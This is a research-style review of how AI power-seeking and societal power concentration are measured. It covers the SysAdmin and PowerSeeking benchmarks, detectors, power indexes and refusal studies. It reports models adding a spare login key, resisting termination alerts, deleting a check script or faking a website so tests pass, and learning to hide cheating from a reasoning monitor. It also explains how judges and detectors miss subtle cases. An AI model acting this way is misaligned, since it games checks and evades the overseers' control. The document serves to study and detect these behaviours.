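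| SysAdmin | Taking resources, evading oversight or resisting termination more than the task requires | A minimum for each task |

The tests in the table define power-seeking differently, so results from one may not carry over to another. A player who takes over a kingdom because the game rewards it would be seeking power by MACHIAVELLI's definition, but SysAdmin's definition would exclude an administrator who needs full access to repair a server.

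Results also depend on how strongly a test pushes models towards seeking power. Without any safeguard, the three models that Wang and colleagues tested took a dangerous step in 43 to 63 percent of runs. GPT-4o's safety training often suppressed the behaviour the benchmark was meant to provoke, so the researchers included a Gemini model that showed more of it. This makes sense for testing a safeguard, which requires some dangerous behaviour to prevent, but it makes the rates a poor guide to how often models seek power when nobody pushes them towards it.

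### SysAdmin

Azarm and colleagues applied less pressure. Each of their seven models worked through ten administration tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The model gave its reasoning with every command, received the results of automatic checks on its work, and could see the names of all the tasks from the start. They chose tasks that a model could complete legitimately but where extra power might look useful.

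They looked for five kinds of power-seeking:

- *Self-preservation*, such as resisting shutdown or creating a way to keep running.
- *Increased autonomy*, such as giving itself permissions that the task doesn't require.
- *Resource acquisition*, such as hoarding computing capacity or collecting unnecessary data.
- *Environment modification*, such as changing parts of the system that have nothing to do with the task.
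- *Strategic concealment*, such as deleting a record of its commands.

For example, a model might correctly restrict remote logins to people with a digital key, but also add its own key so that it could log back in later. The restriction is part of the task, but the extra key gives the model more access than the task requires.

The experiment had four conditions. In one, the instructions included a warning that the model would be terminated if fewer than 70 percent of the checks passed. In another, they included a warning that people would look for shortcuts. The third condition had both warnings, and the fourth had neither. Each model did ten runs of ten tasks in each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models.

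The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82 percent. It flagged 14 (2.00 percent) with no warning, 7 (1.00 percent) with the termination threat, 15 (2.14 percent) with the warning about shortcuts and 15 (2.14 percent) with both. These are too few flags to show that the conditions differed.

Human reviewers rejected 11 of these flags. If the other 2,749 tasks were all harmless, the judge wrongly flagged 11 of 2,760 harmless tasks, a *false-positive rate* of 0.4 percent. Azarm and colleagues used this to correct the rate for each model:

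corrected rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of true cases that the judge catches, which they assumed was 100 percent. The formula gives a corrected rate of 1.43 percent for all models together, or 40 of 2,800. The corrected rates for individual models were 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.54 for GPT-5.2, 1.03 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.78 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, 0.28 for GPT-5 mini and 0 for Grok 4 Fast. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the total.

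### Errors, motives and low ability

In one flagged run, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished its assigned task and then built a data-processing system that nobody had asked for, installing two programs and writing a script. In another, it made up a task of analysing log files. The judge classified both as severe environment modification. The model treated the visible list of task names as permission to start on the tasks and guessed what each involved. Azarm and colleagues expect that the model's score would fall if they counted such hallucinations separately.

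For each of the 40 upheld flags, people who could read the model's commands and stated reasoning judged that it had done more than its task required. The flags are therefore not 40 cases of a model wanting power. They are still useful, because an administrator who misreads a to-do list can do real damage, but a developer would fix a tendency to hallucinate differently from a tendency to seek power.

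Claude Opus 4.6 showed a clearer motive and much less worrying behaviour. When its pass rate fell to 69 percent under the termination threat, it noted that it needed to exceed 70 percent and proposed repairing earlier tasks that had failed. The judge counted this as self-preservation, but an employer might welcome the same behaviour from a human administrator. The model always finished its current task first, stated openly what it was doing, and never gave itself extra permissions.

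Grok 4 Fast had a power-seeking rate of zero, but it completed no more than 43 percent of its tasks in any condition and typically gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns. Across all models, the rate was 8.7 percent on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 percent on tasks that took five or fewer, though Gemini's hallucinations may explain part of this difference. A model that gives up early has fewer chances to seek power, so a rate of zero may reflect a lack of persistence as well as the lack of a tendency to seek power.

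The results also depend on which behaviours are counted as power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its task, with a code it had received at the start. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40 percent of runs. They recorded these refusals as resistance to goal modification and left them out of the power-seeking rates, even though their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination. Including the refusals would have raised the rates considerably.

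There is a case for leaving them out. Opus 4.6 argued that the alert came from a user and that an impostor could have copied the code. The alert did arrive as a user message, because the researchers had no way to send Claude models an official system message mid-conversation. A cautious human administrator might also have refused. A test in which legitimate orders look suspicious can't show whether a model would obey an order it recognised as legitimate.

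Cheating raises a similar difficulty. GPT-5.2 deleted a script that checked its work, and in another task it served a fake copy of a website and redirected the computer to it so that a check would pass. The judge classified these acts as *specification gaming*, meaning satisfying the literal terms of a test without doing the job. It placed each act in only one category, which avoids counting an act twice but doesn't record that disabling a check on one's own work is also a way to evade oversight.

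### Missed cases

Azarm and colleagues tested whether the judge could detect power-seeking by running a *positive control*, a test in which the behaviour is sure to occur. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and carry on despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human reviewers agreed.

This shows that the judge recognises blatant power-seeking. It is weaker evidence that the judge would catch a model that takes one unnecessary permission and gives a plausible reason for it. The researchers had also adjusted the judge's instructions because it flagged too much, telling it to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. That should reduce false alarms, but it could also make the judge miss small excesses.

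Reviewers checked a random sample of 51 unflagged tasks and found no missed cases, then checked more with the same result. Azarm and colleagues extended this finding to all 2,749 unflagged tasks. The sample of 51 would not justify this by itself, because at the 95 percent confidence level it is compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.7 percent, or about 157 missed cases. Reviewers would need to check about 200 unflagged tasks without finding a missed case to be reasonably sure that the judge missed fewer cases than the 40 it found.

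The tasks were also short and always came in the same order, so the study provides little evidence about systems that work for days and gradually accumulate access. Its rates don't describe today's strongest models either, because the most recent models tested were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released more capable ones since.

### Rare behaviour and false alarms

People upheld 40 of the 51 flags in SysAdmin, which is a good result for an automatic judge. If power-seeking were rarer, a much smaller share of the same judge's flags would be correct.

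Suppose a model seeks power once in 10,000 runs, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the harmless runs. It would raise about 40 false alarms for each true case, so only about 2 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 78 percent in SysAdmin. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the *base rate*, the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs.

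For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, a fortieth of the measured rate. To be 95 percent confident that a detector's rate is this low, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, and SysAdmin had fewer than a tenth as many.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Reading 41 transcripts to find one attempt to escape human control would be well worth the time. A company with a million runs a day would have to read about 4,100 transcripts daily, which is expensive but perhaps possible. Automatically stopping the agent after every flag would be harder to justify, since nearly all the interrupted work would be harmless.

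A safeguard can make an agent safe by stopping it from doing almost anything, as Wang and colleagues' experiments illustrate. With one general-purpose safety filter, GPT-4o-mini took no dangerous steps in PowerSeeking Bench, but the share of runs in which it did what the task properly called for fell from 17 percent to 5 percent.

### A general detector on two of the benchmarks

A single detector for many kinds of misbehaviour would be convenient for developers. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of sentences, on ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and power-seeking. The power-seeking examples came from a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B.

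Jev was judged mainly on how well it ranked the cases. The ranking score is the chance that Jev gives a randomly chosen true case a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Given a general question about the relevant failure, Jev had a median score of 0.886 across 31 benchmarks. It scored 0.861 on InstrumentalEval but only 0.728 on the power-seeking part of MACHIAVELLI.

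The MACHIAVELLI result is partly unfair to the detector. Jev saw a scene and two options, but the correct answer depended on consequences that were recorded only in the annotations. The score rose to about 0.83 when Guo and colleagues asked about each option separately, but a detector still cannot reliably identify an outcome that is missing from what it reads. The same would apply to a monitor that saw an agent request a password but not what the agent did with the password.

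On InstrumentalEval, Jev ranked the cases fairly well but did poorly at deciding which ones to flag. Guo and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. Jev scored 0.462 when it flagged every response with a probability of at least one half. Flagging all 31 responses, 9 of which were true cases, would have scored 0.450. With so few responses, one or two different decisions could change the result noticeably.

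It is also uncertain which responses were true cases. Guo and colleagues compared the labels from two judge models and found agreement of 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of Jev's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. Better detectors won't solve this problem until people agree more often on what counts as power-seeking.

Guo and colleagues recommend using ten labelled examples to choose the threshold for a flag. This can work when a third of the examples are true cases. If a system seeks power once in 10,000 runs, only about one random sample of ten in 1,000 will contain a true case. The tester could stage some cases, as Azarm and colleagues did, but a threshold that catches a model ordered to seize control may be too high to catch one that quietly keeps a spare key.

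## What must an indicator of power concentration in society do?

Azarm and colleagues checked their judge by ordering a model to seize extra privileges and seeing whether the judge detected this. Nobody can test an indicator of power concentration in society this way, because that would require staging a takeover. Anyone tracking power among companies, governments and the public has to work with whatever records they leave.

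An indicator of power concentration should warn about the outcome that Stead and Hobbs describe in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026). In that outcome, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire so much power that it severely disempowers most people, and this becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment must all be present. For example, a company that owns most of the world's AI chips has acquired power, but if it rents them to anyone at a fair price and a court could break it up next year, it hasn't severely disempowered most people and its position isn't entrenched.

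The world is still some way from this outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP, no company earns as much as 1 percent, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

### From the definition to requirements

Concentration depends on how much power actors have relative to each other, so an indicator has to measure a company, a ministry and the general public on a common scale. An impact penalty doesn't need such a scale, because it compares what a robot does only with what the same robot could have done otherwise.

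Disempowering a majority is something that one actor does to others. The indicator therefore has to capture power-over as well as resources.

An indicator must use observable data, preferably data that can be collected without the help of the actors being measured, since an actor that is gaining power may not want to publicise it. This rules out calculating POWER or individual power directly, which would require a model of everything a government could do and how the world would respond.

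Entrenchment takes time, so the figures must also be comparable over the years, which is hard to achieve. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Google and Microsoft control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that those three, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent at the end of 2025. If both figures measured the same thing, Meta and Oracle would own less than 5 percent between them, which seems too little for companies of their size. The two sources probably count different things, so combining their figures into one series would show changes that never happened.

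Finally, outsiders must be able to check and challenge an indicator's results, because the indicator influences events once regulators act on it, and the choice of what to count is partly political.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes an indicator of this kind. Kim and colleagues begin with relationships between two actors, because they think a single figure for a company's total power over everyone would be futile. They name academia, civil society, the technology sector and government as a starting point for the groups of actors.

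They describe the power of one actor, A, over another, B, along several dimensions taken mainly from Robert Dahl. For example, A could be a cloud company and B a university laboratory that uses its computers.

- The *bases* of A's power are the resources it can draw on, such as its chips.
- The *means* are the ways A can use them to influence B, such as offering the laboratory free computing time or withdrawing it.
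- The *scope* is the part of B's behaviour that A can affect, such as which topics the laboratory studies.
- The *degree* is how much A can change the probability of a particular action. If the laboratory has a 10 percent chance of dropping a critical study anyway, and a 40 percent chance after a hint from the company, the degree is 30 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also want to record what the influence costs A and what it costs B to comply.

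Now suppose a second company offers the laboratory the same computing time. The first company still has its chips and can still withdraw them, but its hints have little effect. The degree therefore falls towards zero, while a count of chips would stay the same.

This much detail requires a lot of data. Four groups form 12 ordered pairs, because A's power over B differs from B's power over A. With six entries for each pair, the index needs 72 entries, and more if it covers several actions per pair. Kim and colleagues say a final version might split the technology sector into ten actors, which would raise the number of entries to 936.

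Nobody has filled in these entries yet. Kim and colleagues follow a handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which divides building an index into ten steps. They have taken the first, which is to develop a theoretical framework. The next five are to select data, fill in missing values, analyse how the indicators relate to each other, convert them to a common scale, and weight and combine them. The last four are to test how sensitive the result is to these choices, go back to the data to see what drives the result, compare it with other indicators, and present it.

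Kim and colleagues recommend the *Delphi method* for choosing actors, indicators and data sources. Experts from all the groups answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds until the answers are stable. Anonymity makes people from community organisations less likely to defer to experts from large companies, as they might in an open meeting. But it doesn't stop a company's experts from favouring indicators on which their employer looks weak. It also matters a great deal which experts are selected. Kim and colleagues would start with the organisers' own contacts, and recommend a second round of recruitment to correct the resulting bias.

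The index would not have a target of zero, because Kim and colleagues think some differences in power are desirable, such as a government's greater power to pass regulations. Readers would have to judge whether a given disparity is a problem.

### Resources and single numbers

Kim and colleagues cite a 2016 book by David Baldwin, a scholar of international relations, for three common mistakes in measuring power: starting from an incomplete conception of power, reducing power to resources such as money, and reducing it to one number.

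Kim and colleagues' own preliminary assessment comes close to reducing power to resources. They conclude that the technology sector is gaining power relative to the other groups, citing falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. These are all changes in the bases of power. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could also help a university or a newspaper hold companies to account. The conclusion may well be right, but it needs evidence about the degree of power, such as how often companies get the laws they lobby for.

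The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can convert one kind into another but that the four are surprisingly independent. For example, a senior FBI official may have great political power and still struggle to become rich or famous, so a wealth index would greatly understate this official's power.

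A single number also requires a way to weigh different kinds of power against each other, and there may be no good way to do this. For example, it is unclear whether a company with more resources has more power than a government with more ways to compel people. Kim and colleagues still want an overall view that is easy to read, because simple indexes have influenced policy. They would publish a profile of each actor, figures for each pair of actors and a written report, which leaves open how to weight the parts.

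Researchers also disagree about who counts as an actor. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, count some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They base this on what the systems do and take no position on whether the systems are conscious. Kim and colleagues count only the groups that shape AI systems. If a company let an AI system make all its purchasing decisions, the four-actor scheme could count this as a shift of power to the AI system, but Kim and colleagues' index would still attribute all of that power to the company.

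### What market concentration leaves out

The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* is the sum of squared shares that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* applies to business ties. With shares in percent, the formula is:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

The index is 10,000 if a single actor has everything. If four actors have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, it is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Squaring the shares involves a value judgement, because it counts the same gain as worse when a larger actor makes it. This is sensible for someone who fears dominance. If the actor with 20 percent takes 5 percentage points from the smallest actor, the index rises to 3,150, but if the actor with 40 percent takes them instead, it rises to 3,350.

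The formula also ignores many things. Four companies that divide the market for chess programs get the same score as four that divide all the world's computing capacity. The score is the same whether the largest actor is an elected government or a private company, and people who own no share don't affect it.

Suppose the largest of the four actors becomes the only supplier of a part that the second-largest needs, and can therefore dictate that actor's decisions. The four shares don't change, so the index stays at 3,000. If a researcher counts the two as one actor with 70 percent, the index is 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400, which is equivalent to 1.9 equally large actors instead of 3.3.

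The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but someone has to decide when influence amounts to control. That decision requires the kind of information about pairs of actors that Kim and colleagues want to collect. A researcher who is unsure could publish both numbers to show how much the result depends on it.

### Aggregate human power

A different approach is to start with what each person can do. Heitzig and Potham combine the individual power I of everyone in a population into one number, *aggregate human power*:

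P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξ × I) over all people

The *inequality parameter* ξ (xi) must be positive, and a higher value gives more weight to the people with the least power. P was designed as part of an objective for an AI system, but it could in principle also serve as an indicator.

With ξ = 1, if two people each have 4 bits of individual power, each contributes 1/16, so the sum is 1/8 and P is 3. If one person has 7 bits and the other has 1, the total is still 8 bits, but the sum rises to 1/128 + 1/2, or about 0.51, nearly all of it from the person with 1 bit, and P falls to about 0.98.

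Heitzig and Potham build this concern for the weakest into their axioms. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise P, as long as this doesn't reverse their order. They also prove that gains for other people can't always make up for one person's loss. With ξ = 1, if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain for one other person who started with 1 bit can make up for it. With ξ = 3, even gains for seven such people can't make up for it. They acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

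P and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index can move in different directions. The table compares them for four people, with ξ = 1. An individual power of 4 bits corresponds to being able to attain 16 goals for certain, and the index here uses each person's share of the attainable goals.

| Situation | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | P |
|---|---|---|
| All four have 4 bits | 2,500 | 2 |
| One rises to 30 bits | almost 10,000 | 2.4 |
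| One falls to 0 bits | about 3,200 | −0.2 |

When one person becomes vastly more powerful and nobody else loses anything, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises almost to its maximum, but P improves slightly. It improves because one axiom requires P to rise whenever anyone's power rises, and only slightly because, under another axiom, adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves P unchanged. Both axioms make sense if the only concern is that nobody becomes powerless. But someone who could disempower everyone else is dangerous before doing so, and P would fall only when the others' options shrank or the underlying model predicted that they would. Heitzig and Potham also say that they did not investigate people's ability to influence the power of others, so P doesn't directly capture power-over.

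P would also be hard to compare across years, because it falls by one bit whenever the population doubles, even if everyone remains as powerful as before. For example, P is 3 bits for two people with 4 bits of power each, but 2 bits for four such people. Averaging the terms instead of summing them could avoid this. A bigger obstacle is that calculating individual power requires a model that isn't available now, while market shares are.

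### Economic, cultural and political metrics

Kulveit and colleagues, who worry mainly about power passing to AI systems, propose statistics that are closer to available data.

For the economy, they would track the AI share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content comes from humans and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. Their political metrics include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law.

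Labour's share of income is the easiest of these statistics to use, because economists already collect it. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed at around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would stand out. But the share doesn't show who receives the rest. It would fall by the same amount whether the income went to ten billionaires or to a pension fund with ten million members. It therefore indicates how much the economy depends on human work, and only indirectly how concentrated power is.

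The fraction of decisions made by AI is harder to observe. If a manager approves every recommendation from an AI system within a few seconds, it is unclear whether the manager or the system made the decision. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list the difference between helping people and displacing their influence as an open research question. Complex legislation is also an imperfect sign of AI influence, since human lawyers write complex laws too.

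Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units while the share that people control falls from 100% to 20%. People now control 200 units, twice as many as before, and AI systems control the other 800. This is relative disempowerment, but statistics on living standards would show only improvement. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. To distinguish the two cases, an indicator must track both the amount people control and their share of the total.

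An indicator should track how power in one area turns into power in another, for example when companies use profits from AI to lobby against regulation. Separate economic and political figures could each look harmless while this was happening.

Entrenchment needs further indicators. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them, and that loyal AI systems could make these people unnecessary. A researcher could therefore try to count the people whose refusal would stop an order, such as an order to arrest a judge. Some of the data could come from published rules on who must approve such an order, although these people may not dare to refuse.

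### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Kulveit and colleagues also call for closer monitoring of how AI systems influence their users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines this influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has potential for distorted beliefs if Claude confirms a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them, and for distorted action if a user lets Claude write every message to a partner and sends the messages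 unchanged.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred in 0.076 percent of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

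Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found these signs in 0.048 percent of conversations for beliefs, 0.018 percent for actions, and none for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret a message won't go back and tell Claude.

More than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would pass on all but the severe ones.

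To track changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the trend. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the underlying problem grew, even though the study used the same classifier throughout.

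Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average, so a survey of user satisfaction would be a poor substitute for this kind of study.

The study provides evidence about influence on people's beliefs and values, which is close to Lukes's third dimension of power, but it doesn't measure power concentration. Sharma and colleagues' definition concerns what happens to a person within a situation, not what the person is able to do, and they note that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. A country could therefore abolish elections without affecting the rate. The study also doesn't identify who gains power. A user who comes to believe a conspiracy theory is worse off, but neither Anthropic nor anyone else necessarily gains power over them.

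### Whom language models help

AI could also shift power by helping some people more than others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested this with 576 English requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. The requests were split equally between users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, users who wanted someone else to lose power, and users who wanted to take someone else's power for themselves. Another 192 control requests shifted no power but gave models other reasons to refuse.

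They put these requests and several variations to 24 models, half from American and half from Chinese developers, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. On average, the models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of requests to weaken someone, and 23.6 percent of requests to take someone's power. All 24 models refused the first kind of request least often and the third kind most often. The models refused 13.8 percent of requests to take power from one individual and 41.3 percent of requests to take it from a whole society.

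In the result most directly relevant to concentration, Martorell and colleagues pooled the three kinds of power-shifting request and found that the odds of refusal rose by about a third with each step from newcomer to established to dominant user. If this held in real use, it would slow concentration slightly. However, the evidence is fairly weak, and they couldn't detect the effect in any one kind of request.

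Refusals also depended on the nationalities of the user and the target. The odds of refusal were 17 percent lower when a user from China or one of its allies wanted to weaken someone from the US or one of its allies than when the roles were reversed. This was true of both American and Chinese models. The refusal rates themselves differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the bias matters only if it affects a great many conversations. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for power-shifting requests and rose by 43 percent for the control requests.

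Martorell and colleagues say they measured refusals, not actual changes in power. To estimate those changes, a researcher would also have to know who asks for help, how often, and whether the help makes a difference. For example, if dominant users make 1,000 requests and models refuse 40 percent of them, while newcomers make 100 and models refuse 20 percent, the models help dominant users 600 times and newcomers 80 times. This could increase the dominant users' lead even though the models refuse them more often.

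The test conditions also differed from normal use. Each request was a single message, so a user who persisted or tried another model might have got help. The models answered with reasoning switched off, although switching it on reduced refusals in a preliminary check of eight models. Martorell and colleagues also left out requests involving illegal or harmful means, which probably matter most in a coup.

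### Publishing an index that others can check

Some AI indexes are already published regularly, such as Stanford University's AI Index, which includes a yearly score for each country covering research, the economy, policy and other areas. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) describes the *AI Pluralism Index*, which is more closely related to power. It rates developers on how much the people affected by AI can shape it, with equal weight for participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability. The index measures how organisations govern themselves, so a very powerful company could get a high score, but its methods are useful for an index of power.

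Mushkani counts only practices that leave public evidence, such as the minutes of an advisory board. The scoring rules and code are open, each release has a version number, and there is a public procedure for disputes. This makes it possible to challenge a score. But an index of power that counted only public evidence would miss a phone call from a chief executive to a minister.

Comparisons between releases are less reliable. For quantities such as the number of languages a product supports, Mushkani divides log(1 + the number) by log(1 + a reference value), where the reference value is the 95th percentile in that release. If the reference value is 15 languages, a company with seven scores 0.75. If other companies add languages and the next release has a reference value of 31, the same company scores 0.6 without changing anything. Scores from different releases are comparable only if the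 reference value stays the same, though Mushkani says they are comparable because it is fixed for each release.

The index also accounts for missing evidence. Suppose a company has published evidence on four of the ten indicators for accountability, with an average score of 0.75. Mushkani reports 0.75 for the known indicators, 0.3 if all the unknown ones count as zero, and 0.9 if they all count as one. Mushkani recommends using the lowest figure for procurement and other decisions where safety matters, because this rewards companies for publishing more evidence.

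If an index of power counted unknown resources and influence as zero, a company could appear less powerful by disclosing less. A regulator worried about concentration should therefore give more weight to the highest figure consistent with the evidence.

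## Can a measure built for one purpose be used for another?

Counting missing data at its highest plausible value may suit a regulator who worries about concentration of power. The same rule would make a detector useless, because it would flag every system with incomplete records as power-seeking.

| | Impact penalty | Detector | Societal indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose power? | The agent's own, or that of people it affects | The tested system's | That of firms, states, the public and AI systems, relative to each other |
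| Who computes it? | A computer, during training or use | A tester, often with a judge model and human reviewers | Researchers, from whatever records exist |
| Baseline | Usually doing nothing | The least the task requires | An earlier year or an equal distribution |
| Time scale | One step to one episode | One task or conversation | Years |
| Optimised against? | Constantly | Only if developers train on it or select models by it | Slowly, once laws or reputations depend on it |
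| Costlier error | Missing a harmful gain, because the agent will search for it | False alarms if each flag stops the work, misses if people review the flags | Missing a concentration of power until it is entrenched |

A measure could still carry over if these differences didn't affect its results much. To find out, it helps to try some transfers.

### An AUP penalty as a detector

Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), the office robot's penalty was 3 both for taking the meeting-room key and for jamming the door. The penalty for taking the key would be the same if the robot needed a mop from that room. A tester who used the penalty to detect power-seeking would flag all three cases.

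The tester could improve the measure by counting only gains, so that jamming the door scores 0, and by subtracting whatever gain the task requires. The robot that needs the mop then scores 3 − 3 = 0, and the robot with no reason to be in the room scores 3 − 0 = 3. This is a sensible detector, but someone has to work out a new baseline for each task, as Azarm and colleagues did for SysAdmin.

The tester also needs the auxiliary values. In a grid world, an agent can learn them by practising. For a language model with full access to a server, the tester would have to estimate how well the model could do many jobs it hasn't been given. A low score would be least informative for a robot trained on the same penalty, since it might have learned to gain power in ways the penalty doesn't count, such as building a disobedient helper.

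### A detector's score as a training penalty

A developer might subtract a detector's score from a model's reward, hoping to remove power-seeking instead of just recording it. Suppose a model takes more access than it needs in 60 of 1,000 tasks, openly in 50 and with a plausible excuse in 10. The detector catches 90 percent of the open cases and 10 percent of those with an excuse, so it correctly flags 46 of the 60.

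Now suppose training stops 25 of the open cases but teaches the model to find an excuse in the other 25. The model still takes too much access in 35 tasks, and the detector catches only three or four of them. Flags have fallen by over 90 percent, but real cases have fallen by only about 40 percent. Training did some good, but the share of cases the detector catches has dropped from three-quarters to about a tenth.

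This pattern has appeared in an experiment on cheating. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning. Light penalties helped, but under heavy ones the model learned to cheat without revealing its intention in its reasoning. A detector that checks which permissions a model holds should be harder to fool than one that reads its reasoning, though a model with full access to a machine may be able to alter the permission records.

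False alarms also do more damage in training. If power-seeking is so rare that SysAdmin's judge would raise 40 false alarms for each true case, the model might learn to avoid ordinary administrative commands.

### An agent's POWER as a societal indicator

POWER has the advantage of a well-developed theory. Suppose a researcher had a good enough model of the economy to calculate it for companies. One company can choose among 9 outcomes and another among 99, and the researcher draws a separate random reward between 0 and 1 for each outcome. The calculation used for the drinks machines gives the companies scores of 0.90 and 0.99.

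If the researcher converts these POWER scores into shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is about 5,010, compared with 5,000 for two equal companies. Shares based on the number of outcomes give about 8,470. POWER makes the companies look almost equal because someone with a random goal already does well with nine outcomes to choose from. That may be a reasonable way to describe an agent's prospects, but an indicator of concentration has to reflect the difference between the companies.

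Adding up POWER across companies can also count the same opportunity twice, because the measure holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. Suppose the electricity grid has room for one more data centre and neither of two companies is applying for the connection. Each could get it by applying, so both scores include it, although only one company can have it.

### A market-share index as a penalty

Suppose four companies own 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market's ten million chips, which gives an index of 3,000. Suppose also that a designer penalises the largest company's AI purchasing system for raising the index. If the system buys 1,000 chips from the smallest company, the index rises by 0.6. Other companies' trades on the same day could easily change it more, so the penalty would mostly reflect things the system didn't do.

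A more capable system could also lower the index without giving up any chips. If it persuaded the company to split its holdings between two subsidiaries with 20 percent each, the index would fall to 2,200 unless the designer had a rule to count them as one owner.

If the smallest company's system takes 5 percentage points from the largest company, the index falls to 2,750. A penalty on increases in the index would then be zero, and a penalty on the index itself would reward the fall, even if the system caused it by sabotaging the largest company's data centres.

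### Empowering one person at another's expense

Some researchers want an AI system to maximise a measure of human power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested what this does to a bystander. In grids of 25 squares with walls and boxes, a user and a bystander each walked towards their own goals, while an assistant learned to help the user. One version of the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, meaning here how much the user's actions actually influenced their position three steps later. Another tried to infer the user's goal and help with it.

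For comparison, Yang and colleagues calculated the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than the random one did.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising user empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
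| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Any loss, however small, counted as harm, so an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it did harm would score about 50 percent. Most of the figures are therefore not evidence that helping a user tends to harm bystanders, though the 96 percent figure is. That figure also shows how much the objective matters, since the empowerment-maximising assistant could freeze the bystander too. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had less incentive to do so because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

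Individual runs show how the harm happens. In one, an empowerment-maximising assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In a layout where the bystander started trapped in a corner, the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go to that corner.

Yang and colleagues argue that AUP and relative reachability could miss some of these losses. If an assistant carried the bystander from room to room on its own schedule, every room would remain reachable, but the bystander's actions would no longer determine which room they entered next.

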